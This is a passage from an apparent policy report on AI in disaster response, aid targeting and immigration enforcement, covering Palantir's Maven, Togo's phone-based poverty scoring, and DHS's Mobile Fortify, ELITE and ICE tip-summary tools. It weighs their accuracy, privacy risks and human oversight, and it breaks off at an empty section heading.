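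Maven also recommended courses of action during the exercise, which goes further than the uses officials described after Helene. A commander who is given a map of flooded villages still has to choose among them, but if Maven recommends one village first, it has already ranked them, and a busy commander may accept the recommendation. LaCount does not report how often the staff followed the recommendations or whether they were any good.

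The real test came in October 2025, when the remnants of Typhoon Halong hit western Alaska. The storm displaced more than 1,500 people, and rescuers saved 51 people in one day, according to the Ted Stevens Center's *The Alaska National Guard Typhoon Halong Response in Western Alaska* (2026). No roads connect the affected villages to Anchorage, about 400 miles away. The Guard delivered about 354,000 pounds of cargo by air.

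Response teams carried small satellite trackers that sent their positions and short messages to Maven. Maven's map then showed where the teams were, which communities had received supplies and which still needed help. *Alaska Guard launches critical communication method* (McFarland, 2025) describes this as the first use of the trackers and Maven together in a real disaster. The trackers followed responders, who had agreed to the work and benefited from the device's emergency button. As described, the system needed little information about individual residents.

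NGA later wrote that its imagery and Maven-powered tools reduced recovery times and saved lives. The imagery very likely helped rescuers, but NGA gives no figures and does not separate the effect of the images from that of the shared map.

The Ted Stevens Center drew more mixed lessons from a webinar with an Alaska Guard officer and weather officials. It calls a shared operating picture a "force multiplier" but also urges agencies to reduce parallel planning, which suggests that responders had not all been working from one plan. It recommends coordinating near the disaster rather than from a distant hub, but leaders with a good live map may be tempted to stay at headquarters. Many residents evacuated on their own once they knew the way out, which made it harder to track people and plan shelters, so a village marked "supplied" may have received food for people who had already left.

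### From optional tool to standard system

Northern Command had begun moving to Maven before Helene, and in August 2024 its commander, General Gregory Guillot, expected to finish that fall. Aviation Week's *NORTHCOM Transitioning To Maven Data-Sharing Platform* reports that Guillot wanted to share live logistics, targeting and other data with the other combatant commands and to "eliminate the lines on the map" between them. No hurricane made landfall in the United States in 2025, according to NGAUS, the National Guard's association, so that season offered no comparison with Helene.

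In March 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the Pentagon to make Maven a program of record, meaning a formal program with stable funding, by the end of September. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) quotes the memo's aim of helping commanders "fight and win wars". According to a longer version of the story on ArcaMax, the memo also promises rigorous testing standards and clear accountability for performance. Those standards could benefit relief work, but only if someone tests the system on relief tasks, because matching targets with weapons quickly doesn't show that it can produce a complete list of towns still without aid.

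Training had started before the memo. Stenson (2026) reports in *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system* that the National Guard Bureau taught its members to use Maven in February, and that Army instructors then spent a week preparing to teach it. The Army planned an eight-hour course for operators. Terrill (2026) reports in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* that the Marine Corps opened the system to all its commands in October.

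Maven's clearest domestic use in 2026 was for security. Nine states were the first to receive it for the soccer World Cup. In Washington State, where 95 Guard members supported the matches, staff used it to see where troops were and whether anyone needed help. Siemandel (2026) reports in *Washington Guard Tests Project Homeland During World Cup* that the National Guard Bureau was trying to keep Maven after the tournament, and that Washington planned to use it in a disaster exercise the next year. A state may therefore acquire the system for event security and later use it for disaster relief.

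The Coast Guard's November 2026 plan goes further in combining such roles. The service wants Maven to join sensor data, intelligence and crew reports, and its leaders write that they must "drastically compress decision cycles and increase their accuracy", as Harper reports. The same crews rescue people and intercept boats, so one display could serve both tasks. Faster decisions help when someone is drowning, but when a crew is deciding whether to board a vessel, they may leave too little time for anyone to check the alert.

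### Terms to settle before the storm

An agency can decide most of the difficult questions about such a system in advance, when nobody is waiting for water.

A relief agency that adopts a battlefield data system should first decide which data to include. Information about roads, supplies and the positions of responders on duty carries little risk, but information about residents should be included only for a specific purpose. A rescue crew has to know that someone at a certain address depends on oxygen. A planner who routes trucks needs only the number of people in each town, so the planner's map should leave out names.

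Deciding who gets access is difficult because disaster relief requires sharing data widely. Alaska's officers want FEMA, the volunteer Civil Air Patrol and every part of the state's forces to see the same information. An unclassified network, like the one the Army used after Helene, makes that possible. Washington plans to exercise with Maven on both the unclassified and the secret network, but a county official without a clearance would see only the unclassified one. If Northern Command can pass live data to other commands instantly, someone also has to set controls that stop a list of flood survivors from being sent along with the logistics data.

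Deletion has received less attention. The officials who described the Helene deployment wanted lasting data connections and a platform that would be an "enduring presence", but neither news report of their briefing mentions a plan to delete anything. Keeping a connection to FEMA's road data is harmless, but keeping survivors' addresses is risky because the Guard also supports immigration enforcement and policing, and a later commander may find a new use for an old list. Deleting everything would also be a problem, because reviewers need to know what the map showed when a town went without help. The agency could keep dated copies of the map and the delivery records, and delete data about individuals on a fixed date unless they are needed for a claim or investigation.

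Someone must also be responsible for the map. In Alaska, the state's joint operations center managed Maven. After Hurricane Helene, an active-duty corps ran it, while North Carolina kept its own map on a state server. If a federal unit holds the only good map, counties may lose it when the unit leaves, months before recovery ends. A civilian official should have the authority to correct entries and to keep a usable copy after the troops leave.

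Finally, the agency has to plan for losing the system. A storm can cut the network, and a supplier can withdraw or get into a dispute with its customer. Maven had integrated Anthropic's language model, Claude. After a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, DefenseScoop reported that the Pentagon was ready to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic by October 2026. Replacing one component is easier than replacing the whole platform, but the dispute had nothing to do with disasters and could have arisen during one. Staff should run part of every exercise with Maven switched off, using a daily export of the data that an ordinary mapping program or spreadsheet can open.

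### Is the reuse worth it?

Readiness is the best reason to borrow a military system. North Carolina's specialists had to form a team and create their table while people were stranded, whereas Alaska's staff could start with a platform they had already tried. Soldiers who use the same software all year should also make fewer mistakes with it in an emergency. But readiness doesn't guarantee an early start. The 18th Airborne Corps began to move a week after Helene's landfall, and there is no published date for when its map first became useful. A state that already has the system and trained operators will probably gain more than one that waits for a federal unit to bring it.

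Sharing a map also has value, because two agencies with separate maps may both send water to one town and none to the next. But everyone who uses the shared map is then exposed to the same mistakes. If it wrongly marks a bridge as open, all the convoys will head for it, whereas a conflicting second map might have exposed the error. Agencies can get this protection without two complete systems by giving drivers and county officials a quick way to dispute an entry, and by showing the age and source of each one.

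Dependence on Palantir is the concern that will grow most as Maven spreads. The March memo locks in long-term use of the company's technology, according to The Business Standard's *Pentagon to adopt Palantir AI as core US military system*. The Pentagon's AI chief said in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026) that Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems by September 2026. Fewer systems mean less copying between them, but also fewer alternatives if the price rises or the software fails. North Carolina also depended on a commercial supplier, so it shared this risk, but it had some protection because its data sat on its own server, in a program that many civilian agencies already knew. States with Maven also depend on the federal government for continued access.

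Officers' own statements give some support to the objection that relief becomes training for war. One official told DefenseScoop that the "reps and sets" of the Helene response would make the military more effective everywhere, though the officials would not discuss how it might help tune Maven for combat. At a June 2026 briefing published by the National Guard (2026), Major General Win Burkett described domestic missions as practice for every "warfighting function". Skills also move from security missions to relief. A Texas Guard official at the same briefing said that drone pilots from the border mission had used their experience to search for victims of the 2025 Kerrville floods.

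It is not wrong in itself for soldiers to learn from relief work. A family that receives water is no worse off because the soldier who planned the delivery also became a better planner, and the Kerrville searchers were probably more useful because they had flown on the border. The objection becomes serious if commanders choose Maven to give soldiers practice when a simpler state map would serve the counties better, or if developers use survivors' data to improve targeting. People in a flood cannot refuse to appear in an aerial image or a FEMA survey, so they cannot meaningfully consent to the use of their data for targeting. A support agreement should prohibit that use in writing and let the civilian agency that asked for help choose the map.

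## Choosing who receives aid

Maven's map could show which towns still needed supplies, but an agency that cannot help everyone must also choose which residents to help. A model's forecast can trigger the release of money before a disaster, which determines when and where aid goes. Agencies can also use model scores to rank households by estimated need and decide who receives aid.

### Releasing money before a flood

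Relief money usually arrives after the damage is visible. In 2020 the United Nations tried to act earlier in Bangladesh, where monsoon floods cover about a quarter of the country each year. The UN's Centre for Humanitarian Data describes a two-step trigger. On July 4 a European forecasting system put the chance of severe flooding along the Jamuna River in mid-July at more than 50 percent. The UN's emergency fund then released $5.2 million so that three UN agencies could prepare. Less than a week later, Bangladesh's forecasters predicted that the river would pass an agreed danger level, and the agencies began to hand out cash, livestock feed, storage drums and hygiene kits.

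These forecasts rely mainly on models of rainfall and rivers, not on software that learns from data. But the arrangement delegated a decision just as one based on an AI forecast would. Officials had already agreed on the trigger, the money and the plan, so the forecast determined when the money was released. That seems defensible, because the decision only brought help and a false alarm would mostly have cost money. The Centre's analysts compared both forecasts with flood records going back to 1987 and recommended thresholds that only severe floods should reach. The two steps also make false alarms cheaper, since the first pays only for preparation.

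Published counts of the people reached differ. The Centre reported 200,000. Ali, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *AI Adoption Across Mission-Driven Organizations*, report that over 220,000 people were helped before the flood and over 320,000 in total, at roughly half the cost per person of the 2019 response. Seppo (2021), in *Bangladesh Rapid Response*, reports 321,715 people directly reached, against a plan of 390,000. Dividing the $5.2 million by 321,715 gives about $16 per person. A low cost per person can also mean a smaller aid package, so these figures alone don't show that early aid was better value.

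The evidence for the cash is better. The World Food Programme sent about $53 to each of some 23,000 households a week before the local flood peak, according to the Centre for Disaster Protection's *The importance of being timely in climate disaster response*. In 2017 and 2019, help had come about 100 days after the peak. The Center for Global Development reports that recipients were 52 percent less likely to go a day without eating during the flood. They were also more likely to move relatives and animals to safety and to stock up on food. The study compared them with households that got no cash, but the cash was not randomly assigned, and the 52 percent figure is based on what people remembered.

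The study provides fairly good evidence that cash helped, but only weak evidence that early cash helps more, because it did not compare cash before a flood with the same cash afterward. The weak evidence is that adults in households that got the cash a day earlier ate slightly better three months later. The World Food Programme paid cash in the same river basin again in 2024, and *Forecast Based Anticipatory Action Impact Evaluation 2024* (Christian, 2025) documents a household survey for evaluating those payments.

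Over two-fifths of the people who received the money lived in extreme poverty, compared with 14 percent of the country, according to the Centre for Disaster Protection's *Dignity in the face of disaster*. Some of that difference may come from choosing a poor, flood-prone area rather than from how households within it were chosen.

### Scoring households in Togo

To choose among households, an agency needs to know how poor they are, but many governments have no recent income records. *Geographic microtargeting of social assistance with high-resolution poverty maps* describes the usual workaround. Researchers survey a sample of households, match the answers to satellite images or phone records, and train a model to predict wealth from the images or records. The model can then estimate the wealth of people who weren't surveyed.

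Togo, in West Africa, used this method during the COVID-19 pandemic. Its Novissi program began in April 2020 by paying informal workers around the capital, whom it identified from a voter registry. The government then wanted to reach the rural poor. Aiken, Bellue and colleagues (2022) helped develop the design for this expansion and describe it in *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid*. The program first used satellite-based estimates of wealth to select the 100 poorest of Togo's 397 cantons, the country's smallest administrative units. It then used a second model, based on records of calls and texts, to estimate how poor each phone subscriber in those cantons was. There was enough money to cover 29 percent of people there, so the program paid those it estimated to be poorest.

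The phone model missed 53 percent of the poorest 29 percent. Choosing whole cantons would have missed 67 percent, and choosing whole prefectures, the next larger units, would have missed 61 percent. A survey-based score would probably have done better, but it requires a register of households, which Togo did not have. In a simulated nationwide program, such a score missed 37 percent of the poorest, and the phone model missed 50 percent. A much simpler rule, paying people who do farm work, the poorest occupation, missed 48 percent.

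The rural figures have two weaknesses. First, the phone survey used to check the model did not measure spending, so the researchers estimated poverty from other answers, using a formula that accounts for about 48 percent of the variation in spending. They also trained the model on these estimates, so some of its predictions may appear correct only because they repeat the estimates' errors. Second, the survey reached only people with phones.

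Registration was also a barrier. People needed a phone, a recently used SIM card and a voter card, and in rural areas only 33 percent of women had a phone, against 71 percent of men. About 40 percent of eligible people tried to register, and 72 percent of those succeeded, after four attempts on average. If the poorest registered at the same rates as everyone else, the model would have assessed about 29 of every 100 and selected about 14. A perfect model would have selected all 29, but better registration could have raised the number much further.

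Aiken and colleagues found that the model did not wrongly exclude women more often than men, which is reassuring about the score but doesn't help a woman who had no phone to register with. They also found that precision dropped by 10 to 14 percent when the model or the phone records were about 18 months old, which would cancel most of the advantage over choosing recipients by location. An agency that trains a model years before a disaster may therefore gain very little from it.

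### What later studies found

*Scalable Targeting of Social Protection* (Aiken, Ashraf and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up study, compared phone scores with older methods in the same villages. It took place in 2023 in southern Bangladesh, where a cash program aimed to reach the poorest 21 percent of households. The researchers measured the spending of about 5,000 households and checked how many of the poorest each method found. The survey-based score used 45 facts about a household, such as its size and roof. For the community method, 12 to 25 residents met and agreed on who was worst off.

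| Method | Rural Togo, poorest 29% | Togo nationwide (simulated), poorest 29% | Southern Bangladesh, poorest 21% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey-based score | Not measured | 63% | 52% |
| Phone model | 47% | 50% | 32% |
| Poorest occupations | 41% | 52% | Not measured |
| Poorest places (best version) | 39% | 48% | 24% |
| Community choice | Not measured | Not measured | 26% |
| Chance | 30% | 29% | 21% |

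The phone model beat chance by much less in Bangladesh than in Togo. It was better than the community at finding the households with the lowest spending, but residents were looking for those with the lowest social and economic standing. They chose widows and widowers more often than the models did. Someone who considers a widow's isolation a form of need would not count all of those choices as errors.

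Phone scoring can still be the best choice when money is short. If a program must screen a million households to make a few thousand grants, interviewers' wages could use up much of the budget. Aiken and colleagues estimate that phone scores would do the most good in up to 30 percent of countries' social assistance programs, because the savings would outweigh the extra errors.

Phone records can help disaster relief agencies find people who have been poor for years, but they are a weak guide to who has nothing to eat this week. *Predicting Well-Being with Mobile Phone Data* (Aiken, Blumenstock and colleagues, 2026) tested models that use phone records in Afghanistan, Côte d'Ivoire, Malawi and Togo. The correlation between predicted and actual wealth ranged from 0.20 to 0.59, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The correlation was only 0.04 to 0.17 for food security and close to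 zero for income. A shopkeeper whose stock has just washed away may still have the phone history of a fairly prosperous person.

Combining data sources may help identify poor households more accurately. *Poverty Mapping* (2026), a review of the field, reports that in Afghanistan phone and survey data together had a 78 percent chance of ranking a randomly chosen poor household as needier than a better-off one. The phone model in rural Togo had a 70 percent chance, compared with 50 percent for random guessing.

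### What appeals can add

Since even good scores miss many people, an agency should consider reserving some grants for needy households the model misses. Suppose it has 3,000 grants for the 3,000 neediest of 10,000 households, and 65 percent of the households its model picks are among the neediest, slightly better than the best score in the table. If the agency awards every grant using the model, it reaches 1,950 of the neediest households. The other 1,050 get nothing because those grants go to less needy households.

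Now suppose that the model fills only 2,700 places and people who appeal fill the other 300, with reviewers right 90 percent of the time:

2,700 × 0.65 + 300 × 0.90 = 1,755 + 270 = 2,025

With appeals, the agency reaches 75 more of the neediest with the same number of grants. The gain is larger if the model is less accurate. At the 47 percent accuracy of the rural Togo model, appeals would raise the number of the neediest it reaches from 1,410 to 1,539.

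The calculation assumes that the model is equally accurate for all its picks. In practice, the 300 picks replaced through appeals would be its least certain ones, so the true gain is probably larger. The reviewers' 90 percent accuracy is harder to achieve, because only 1,245 of the 7,300 households left after the model's picks, about one in six, are among the neediest. Reviewers must find 270 of these. If they are right less than 65 percent of the time, fewer of the neediest households receive aid than if there were no appeals.

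Who appeals also matters. A family that gave up after four attempts to register by phone is unlikely to appeal, while a better-off family with a literate relative may do so at once. An agency could send local workers to look for people the model missed instead of waiting for complaints. It should also set a date for releasing unused places so that grants don't sit in reserve.

### A queue that cannot reject

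*AllotNet* (Nowak, 2026) proposes a system that "may build a queue for human review" but may not refuse anyone aid on its own. Nowak treats this central rule as a fixed limit because of earlier scandals over automated welfare decisions, including Australia's Robodebt.

AllotNet is meant to learn its priorities from people in many countries. Volunteers work through 27 invented dilemmas in which the budget never covers everyone. The model uses their choices to estimate how much weight they give to each of seven criteria. It allows for eight groups of people with different priorities, since a single average could match nobody's views. Another part of the system scores real households on the same criteria, using their answers to an intake form. A planner then divides the budget using predictions of how each aid package would change a household's situation.

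A ban on rejection is not enough, as the planner's results show. Nowak ran the planner on 400,000 invented households with a budget of $12 million, and only 384 of the 1,000 households with the highest need scores received a plan. The planner favors packages that remove the most need per dollar, and large families cost more to help. One household, ranked 281st for need, was 97 percent short of the cost of its basic needs and got nothing, while another, ranked 221,544th, was about 6 percent short and got a small grant.

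Nobody rejected the first household, but it stayed in the queue until the money ran out. Nowak acknowledges that reviewers must know the queue is not in order of need, and that a program may need an extra rule to protect large households. Reviewers also need money to help a family that the planner passed over, which a reserve like the 300 grants in the example would provide.

AllotNet's training data are also all invented. Nowak wrote a set of moral preferences, generated 5.6 million sessions from simulated people who held them, and tested whether the model could recover the preferences. The model passed all 16 checks and ranked the seven criteria in the correct order. This is a sensible first test because the true preferences behind real moral choices are unknown. But the simulated people, who came in eight types, judged each option by adding up weighted criteria, just as the model does.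 The test therefore shows that AllotNet can find the kind of pattern it was built to find, but provides no evidence that real people judge this way. The data exclude the only real sessions so far, which came from 12 people who tried out the study before its launch.

The planner achieved 99.4 percent of the best possible result, but only in simulation. On four real household surveys, it left out between 23 and 78 percent of the households with the worst food insecurity. Nowak is keeping the names of the seven criteria secret until August 2030 so that they do not influence future volunteers. That may be good practice for an experiment, but until then no agency could tell a family which criteria were used to rank it. Nowak does not propose using the model for real aid yet and says this would need a separate ethics review.

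European law would cover only some uses of such a tool. The AI Act's high-risk rules on public assistance apply to public authorities and those acting on their behalf, so a charity that ranks its own applicants may fall outside them. According to Nowak, an amendment has moved the start date of these rules to December 2, 2027.

### When one model feeds another

A relief operation may combine a forecast, a flood map, a need score and a route planner, each from a different organization. Aylett-Bullock and Luengo-Oroz (2022), in *Multi-AI Complex Systems in Humanitarian Response*, describe how such a combination can fail. An analyst uses AI to map a flood. A second team feeds the map into a model that finds the worst-hit people and plans a route to them. A response team follows the route to the wrong place and blames the map, although the route model made the mistake. The analyst then changes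 the map, which was correct, and the next route is worse.

The case is hypothetical, but the mechanism is plausible because responders see only the final result. Errors also compound. If a flood map finds 90 percent of the flooded villages and a score finds 65 percent of the neediest households in them, together they find about 59 percent of the neediest households, even though each may have passed its own test. When a family goes without help, each team can truthfully say it relied on the information it was given.

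Aylett-Bullock and Luengo-Oroz suggest making someone responsible for the whole chain of models, including the parts that person does not control. That person could record which version of each model produced which output, and test all the models together on a past disaster. Responders should take complaints to that person first, rather than to the team they suspect caused the problem.

### Humanitarian principles and military help

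Aid organizations judge their work by four principles, which the UN General Assembly has endorsed. Humanity means relieving suffering wherever it occurs. Impartiality means giving aid according to need alone, starting with the most urgent cases. Neutrality means not taking sides in a conflict or political dispute. Independence means keeping decisions about aid separate from anyone's political, economic or military aims.

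An inaccurate score mainly threatens impartiality. Togo's program selected people by need and by whether they had a phone, and AllotNet's planner selected them partly by family size. Neutrality and independence depend more on who runs the system and who can see its data. These principles also help aid reach people, because armed groups are more likely to let a convoy through, and frightened people are more likely to come forward, if they believe the aid workers serve no army. Ali and colleagues interviewed 15 technology specialists and found that concerns about neutrality and community trust could lead organizations to limit or reject AI. Only three of the 15 worked for humanitarian organizations, so the study provides little evidence of how common such refusals are in relief work.

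The Oslo Guidelines, an international agreement on practice from 1994, cover foreign military help in peacetime disasters. They advise using foreign forces only where there is no comparable civilian alternative, and keeping the operation under civilian direction. They also distinguish between handing aid directly to people, transporting it, and providing general support such as repairing roads. Agencies should be more cautious the closer soldiers come to the recipients. Separate guidelines cover help during conflicts.

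Neither set governs the National Guard when it works in its own country, but the distinction between handing out aid and transporting it also helps decide what data soldiers need. A crew that only transports aid can work without names, as can a planner who routes trucks.

### Who holds the list

The phone company records used to identify poor people also show whom a person called, when, for how long and from roughly where. In the four-country study, Aiken and colleagues found that records of calls and movements predicted wealth nearly as well as all the phone data together. A security agency looking for someone would want the same records, so an aid agency that shares its scoring data with soldiers may be giving them a way to track people.

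Data collected for aid have already reached a government that recipients had reason to fear. Human Rights Watch reported in 2021 that the UN refugee agency had registered Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh, who needed the registration to get aid. Bangladesh then gave Myanmar the names and biometric data of at least 830,000 people so that Myanmar could check who might return. Myanmar's army had driven most of them out. Refugees told Human Rights Watch that nobody had properly asked for their consent, while the UN agency said that staff had asked and that people who refused still got aid. The case did not involve an AI score, but it shows that consent means little when a family believes its food depends on giving it.

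Security specialists share this worry. At a panel covered by ADF, a magazine published by US Africa Command, former State Department official Susan Wolfinbarger warned that such technologies could be used to target displaced people. Another panelist, Aaron Opdyke of the World Bank, said that avoiding AI entirely may sometimes be more effective.

The 2023 study in Bangladesh, conducted in the district where most of the Rohingya refugees live, handled data more carefully. Aiken and colleagues asked surveyed households for permission and gave the phone companies code that turned each person's records into 1,578 summary statistics. The researchers, the charity and the government never saw phone records with names attached. This is a good model for other programs, but it would be harder to follow on a national scale, where an agency may want to score millions of people before speaking to any of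 them.

The strongest argument for military involvement is that armed forces may be the only ones able to deliver aid. No road led from Anchorage to the Alaskan villages damaged by Typhoon Halong, so the National Guard flew in supplies. Refusing such help to protect neutrality would sacrifice the principle of humanity, which is the reason for giving aid. But the military can fly in aid without having the list of recipients. A civilian agency can keep the names and scores, tell the crew how much to bring, and send someone along to hand out the supplies. With this separation, however, a crew that finds an empty house must radio someone to ask where the family went, and the radio may not work.

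Keeping disaster aid separate from immigration enforcement is harder in the United States, because FEMA and ICE belong to the same department. A parent without legal status might avoid applying for aid, even for a child who qualifies. Accuracy tests would not detect this, because the family never appears in the data. An agency can look for missing applicants by comparing the number of applications with the number of damaged homes in each neighborhood, and by asking local churches and clinics why people did not apply.

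## Using AI to identify and locate people for enforcement

DHS also uses AI to identify people, suggest where they may live and decide which crime tips its staff should read first. Mistakes can send armed officers to the wrong home or put the wrong person in custody. Mobile Fortify, ELITE and ICE's tip summaries each leave the final decision to a person, so avoiding these mistakes depends heavily on what that person can check before acting.

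### Mobile Fortify: a name from a face

Mobile Fortify is a phone app that agents use to photograph a face or an identity document, or to capture fingerprints. The app sends the data to CBP, whose systems compare it with government records and return possible matches with biographical details, according to *Mobile Fortify*, an entry in DHS's 2025 AI inventory. The agent then decides whether to question the person further, release them or detain them.

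CBP owns and runs the matching models, using technology from the company NEC. ICE only displays the results, and the department acknowledges that ICE did not train, test or evaluate the models. Any evidence that the app works must therefore come from CBP. Tests on travelers facing a camera at an airport desk would not show how well the app works on a dark street.

The databases include many people who have done nothing wrong. They hold more than 1.2 billion face images, according to Bloomberg News' *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026). The sources include passport and visa photographs, according to Biometric Update's *ICE facial recognition app Mobile Fortify powered by NEC*. Suspicion depends on the record attached to a match, not on the match itself. That record can include a deportation order, as the legal advocacy group Just Futures Law (2026) explains.

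According to a DHS privacy analysis described in the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE launches new facial recognition app to identify people*, the app searches by face first and turns to fingerprints if it finds no match. People cannot opt out, and DHS keeps the images for 15 years, even those of US citizens. The order of the searches is a weakness because fingerprints can identify someone the face search missed, but the app does not use them to check whether a face match is wrong.

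The analysis also concluded that the app needed a privacy impact assessment, but CBP and ICE privacy officers decided that existing documents were enough. The privacy group EPIC and its allies objected in their *Coalition Letter on ICE Mobile Fortify* (2025) that ICE had never assessed this particular app.

DHS classes the Mobile Fortify app as high-impact. In January 2026, eight months after agents began using it on the public, ICE still listed the app's testing, impact assessment, fail-safe and appeal process as "in progress".

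### Two wrong names for one woman

The best documented misidentification happened during an immigration raid in Oregon, probably in October 2025. Agents used ICE's facial recognition app on a detained woman and got two different names, both wrong. The account comes from a CBP official's testimony, obtained by 404 Media for *ICE’s Facial Recognition App Misidentified a Woman. Twice*. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1353* gives the location and notes that the date is approximate.

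ICE has described the app's results as a "definitive" determination of a person's immigration status. That is hard to reconcile with this case, in which the app identified one woman as two different people, or with DHS's own inventory entry, which refers only to "possible matches". An agent who believes the results are definitive has no reason to investigate further after the first result. Scanning again can expose a mistake, as it should have in Oregon, but two scans that agree are weaker evidence than they seem, because a person who resembles someone else in the database will still resemble them in the second scan.

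One case shows that the failure can happen, but not how often. People the app wrongly matched may never find out, and an agent who notices the mistake and lets someone go may have little reason to report it.

CBP's internal AI directive prohibits staff from using AI as the "sole basis" for a law enforcement action, according to Fast Company's *Here are Custom and Border Protection's rules for using AI*, which draws on a copy released under a public records request. Staff should also verify AI-generated content before acting on it. The magazine's sources worried that the directive contains several workarounds. DHS's Directive 139-08 applies a similar rule to ICE agents.

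The value of the rule depends on what counts as a second basis. Suppose the app matches a man to a stranger's file, and the file contains a deportation order. The order doesn't give the agent a second reason to detain him, because it is relevant only if the match is right. A second basis has to come from a source other than the match, such as the man's documents, his fingerprints or a phone call to his employer.

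CBP's Mobile Identify app, launched in 2025 for state and local police who help with immigration enforcement, gave officers even less information to weigh. According to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project, after a scan the app displayed an instruction either to contact ICE to detain the person or to let the person go. An officer who sees only an instruction cannot compare a name or birth date with the person's papers, so the decision is very nearly delegated to the app.

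CBP offered Mobile Identify until December 2025, according to a fact sheet on the *Realigning Mobile Phone Biometrics for American Privacy Protection Act*, a bill from House Homeland Security Committee Democrats. The bill would restrict Mobile Identify and one other app to ports of entry and require DHS to destroy citizens' images and fingerprints within 12 hours. ICE, however, plans to give potentially more than a thousand agencies a face recognition app for checking immigration status, Cox (2026) reports in *ICE's Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces*.

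### Why a small error rate can produce many wrong matches

Even an accurate app can often be wrong when it reports a match. Suppose agents scan 10,000 people to find those with deportation orders, and 200 of them have one. The app identifies 95 percent of those 200 and wrongly matches 1 percent of everyone else to someone with an order.

Correct matches: 200 × 0.95 = 190

False matches: 9,800 × 0.01 = 98

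Share of matches that are wrong: 98 ÷ (190 + 98) = 34%

About a third of the matches are wrong, although the app gives the right answer in almost 99 percent of all scans. It also misses ten people on the list. The result changes a great deal with the assumptions:

| Assumptions | Correct matches | False matches | Share of matches that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 190 | 98 | 34% |
| 2,000 of the 10,000 are on the list | 1,900 | 80 | 4% |
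| 20 of the 10,000 are on the list | 19 | About 100 | 84% |
| 200 on the list, stricter threshold (90% detection, 0.1% false matches) | 180 | About 10 | 5% |

Whom the agents scan can matter as much as the software. If they scan only people who resemble a wanted person and answer the door at that person's address, many of those scanned may be on the list, but very few will be if the agents scan everyone at a bus stop. The stricter threshold would miss ten more people on the list but avoid 88 false matches.

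None of these figures is public for Mobile Fortify. DHS's inventory entry omits error rates, how many people agents scan, how many of them are on a list and how often a match leads to detention. The real share of wrong matches could be much lower than a third, or higher.

The larger the database, the more likely a search is to produce a false match. If a search compared a face with all 1.2 billion images, and each comparison had an independent one-in-a-billion chance of a false match, about 70 percent of searches would produce at least one. To keep that to 1 percent of searches, the chance of a false match in each comparison could be only about eight in a trillion. Searching fewer records would reduce the risk.

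False matches also fall mostly on the people agents scan most. Gurmu, Opoti and Mohamed (2026) write in *Black Migrants Bear Brunt of ICE's Facial Recognition Push* that face recognition played an "integral role" in Operation Metro Surge, a large immigration operation in Minnesota in early 2026. They are advocates and give no count of scans, but their concern about uneven effects does not depend on biased software. If an app is equally accurate for everyone and 80 percent of scans take place in one community, that community will get about 80 percent of the false matches.

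### ELITE: an address from a file

ICE's deportation officers need current addresses, which may be hard to find in scanned warrants and criminal records. Palantir's ELITE (Enhanced Leads Identification & Targeting for Enforcement) uses a commercial language model to extract addresses from these records. Officers review the leads, decide which ones they can act on and share them with other offices, according to DHS's *Enhanced Lead Identification and Targeting*.

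A more powerful product, ELITE, can fill a map with potential deportation targets, bring up a dossier on each person and give a "confidence score" for the person's address, according to 404 Media's *Here is the User Guide for ELITE*. The scores draw on data from the Department of Health and Human Services and other agencies. The digital rights group EFF points out that the health department's data include data from Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes. ICE may therefore have addresses that people gave to get medical care.

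DHS determined that ELITE was not high-impact, reasoning that the AI only extracts and standardizes addresses and that officers check the output and base enforcement decisions on a full investigation. This argument has some merit because the federal rules cover only the parts of a system that use AI, and plotting points on a map does not require it.

But an address can be the main reason for going to a house, even if it is not the main reason for the arrest. The map can also influence which neighborhood officers go to. EFF, citing 404 Media, says ICE uses ELITE to find places where many people it might detain could be living. If officers choose a street because it has the most dots on the map, the extracted addresses are a principal basis for that choice. DHS's explanation does not cover this use.

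Human reviewers can catch some address errors more easily than others. If the model misreads a house number, an officer can find the mistake by opening the warrant. But if the model copied the address correctly and the person moved out two years ago, the warrant will show the same outdated address. Suppose the map shows 50 addresses in a neighborhood and 80 percent are current. Officers who visit them all will go to ten homes where the person they want no longer lives, and may question whoever answers the door. The confidence score could help them skip those homes, but only if addresses with a score of 80 are current about 80 percent of the time. ICE could check this using the results of past visits.

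*ICE pays bounties to find immigrants as AI tools misidentify people* (YAC News, December 2026) reported that ICE pays contractors bonuses for finding immigrants and maps homes with Palantir software, and that two in three street arrests were of people without a criminal record. YAC News is a little-known outlet, so these claims need confirmation. The bonuses are more relevant to accuracy than the arrest figure, because a contractor who earns more for each person found has a reason to submit doubtful addresses, unless ICE pays only for correct ones. The arrest figure would not show that ICE had the wrong people, since someone can be deportable without having committed a crime.

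### Tip summaries: what an analyst reads first

ICE's tip line receives reports from the public through a web form. Since May 2025, a language model supplied through Palantir has written a short English summary of each web tip, whatever its original language, and recommended a case category from a fixed list, according to DHS's *AI-Enhanced ICE Tip Processing*. Analysts read the summary before they review the details, and the categories help them find and act on urgent tips sooner.

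This tool mainly affects the order in which analysts read tips, and its most serious mistake could be a false negative. If it puts a message about someone held against their will in a routine category, an analyst may not open it for days. A summary can also make a tip sound more certain than it was. For example, someone might write that a restaurant owner "may" be keeping workers' passports, and the summary might leave out "may". The analyst can correct this by reading the original, though that takes longer if it is in Somali. Analysts can click a button to translate the fuller description of the alleged violation.

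DHS classes the tool as not high-impact and gives no reason. It did not have to give one, because it placed the tool outside the categories that the White House presumes to be high-impact. That placement seems doubtful, because one of those categories covers translation that directly informs an agency's decision, and an English summary of a foreign-language tip is at least partly a translation. DHS could reply that the analyst's review comes before any decision. It should at least have to put that argument in writing, because a summary that leads an analyst to set a tip aside may be the only part of the tip that anyone reads.

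ICE could test the tool by having analysts categorize a random sample of original tips without seeing the model's output, then comparing their categories with the model's. The sample should include many tips in languages other than English, and the comparison should focus on urgent tips that the model put in routine categories.

### What has reached the courts

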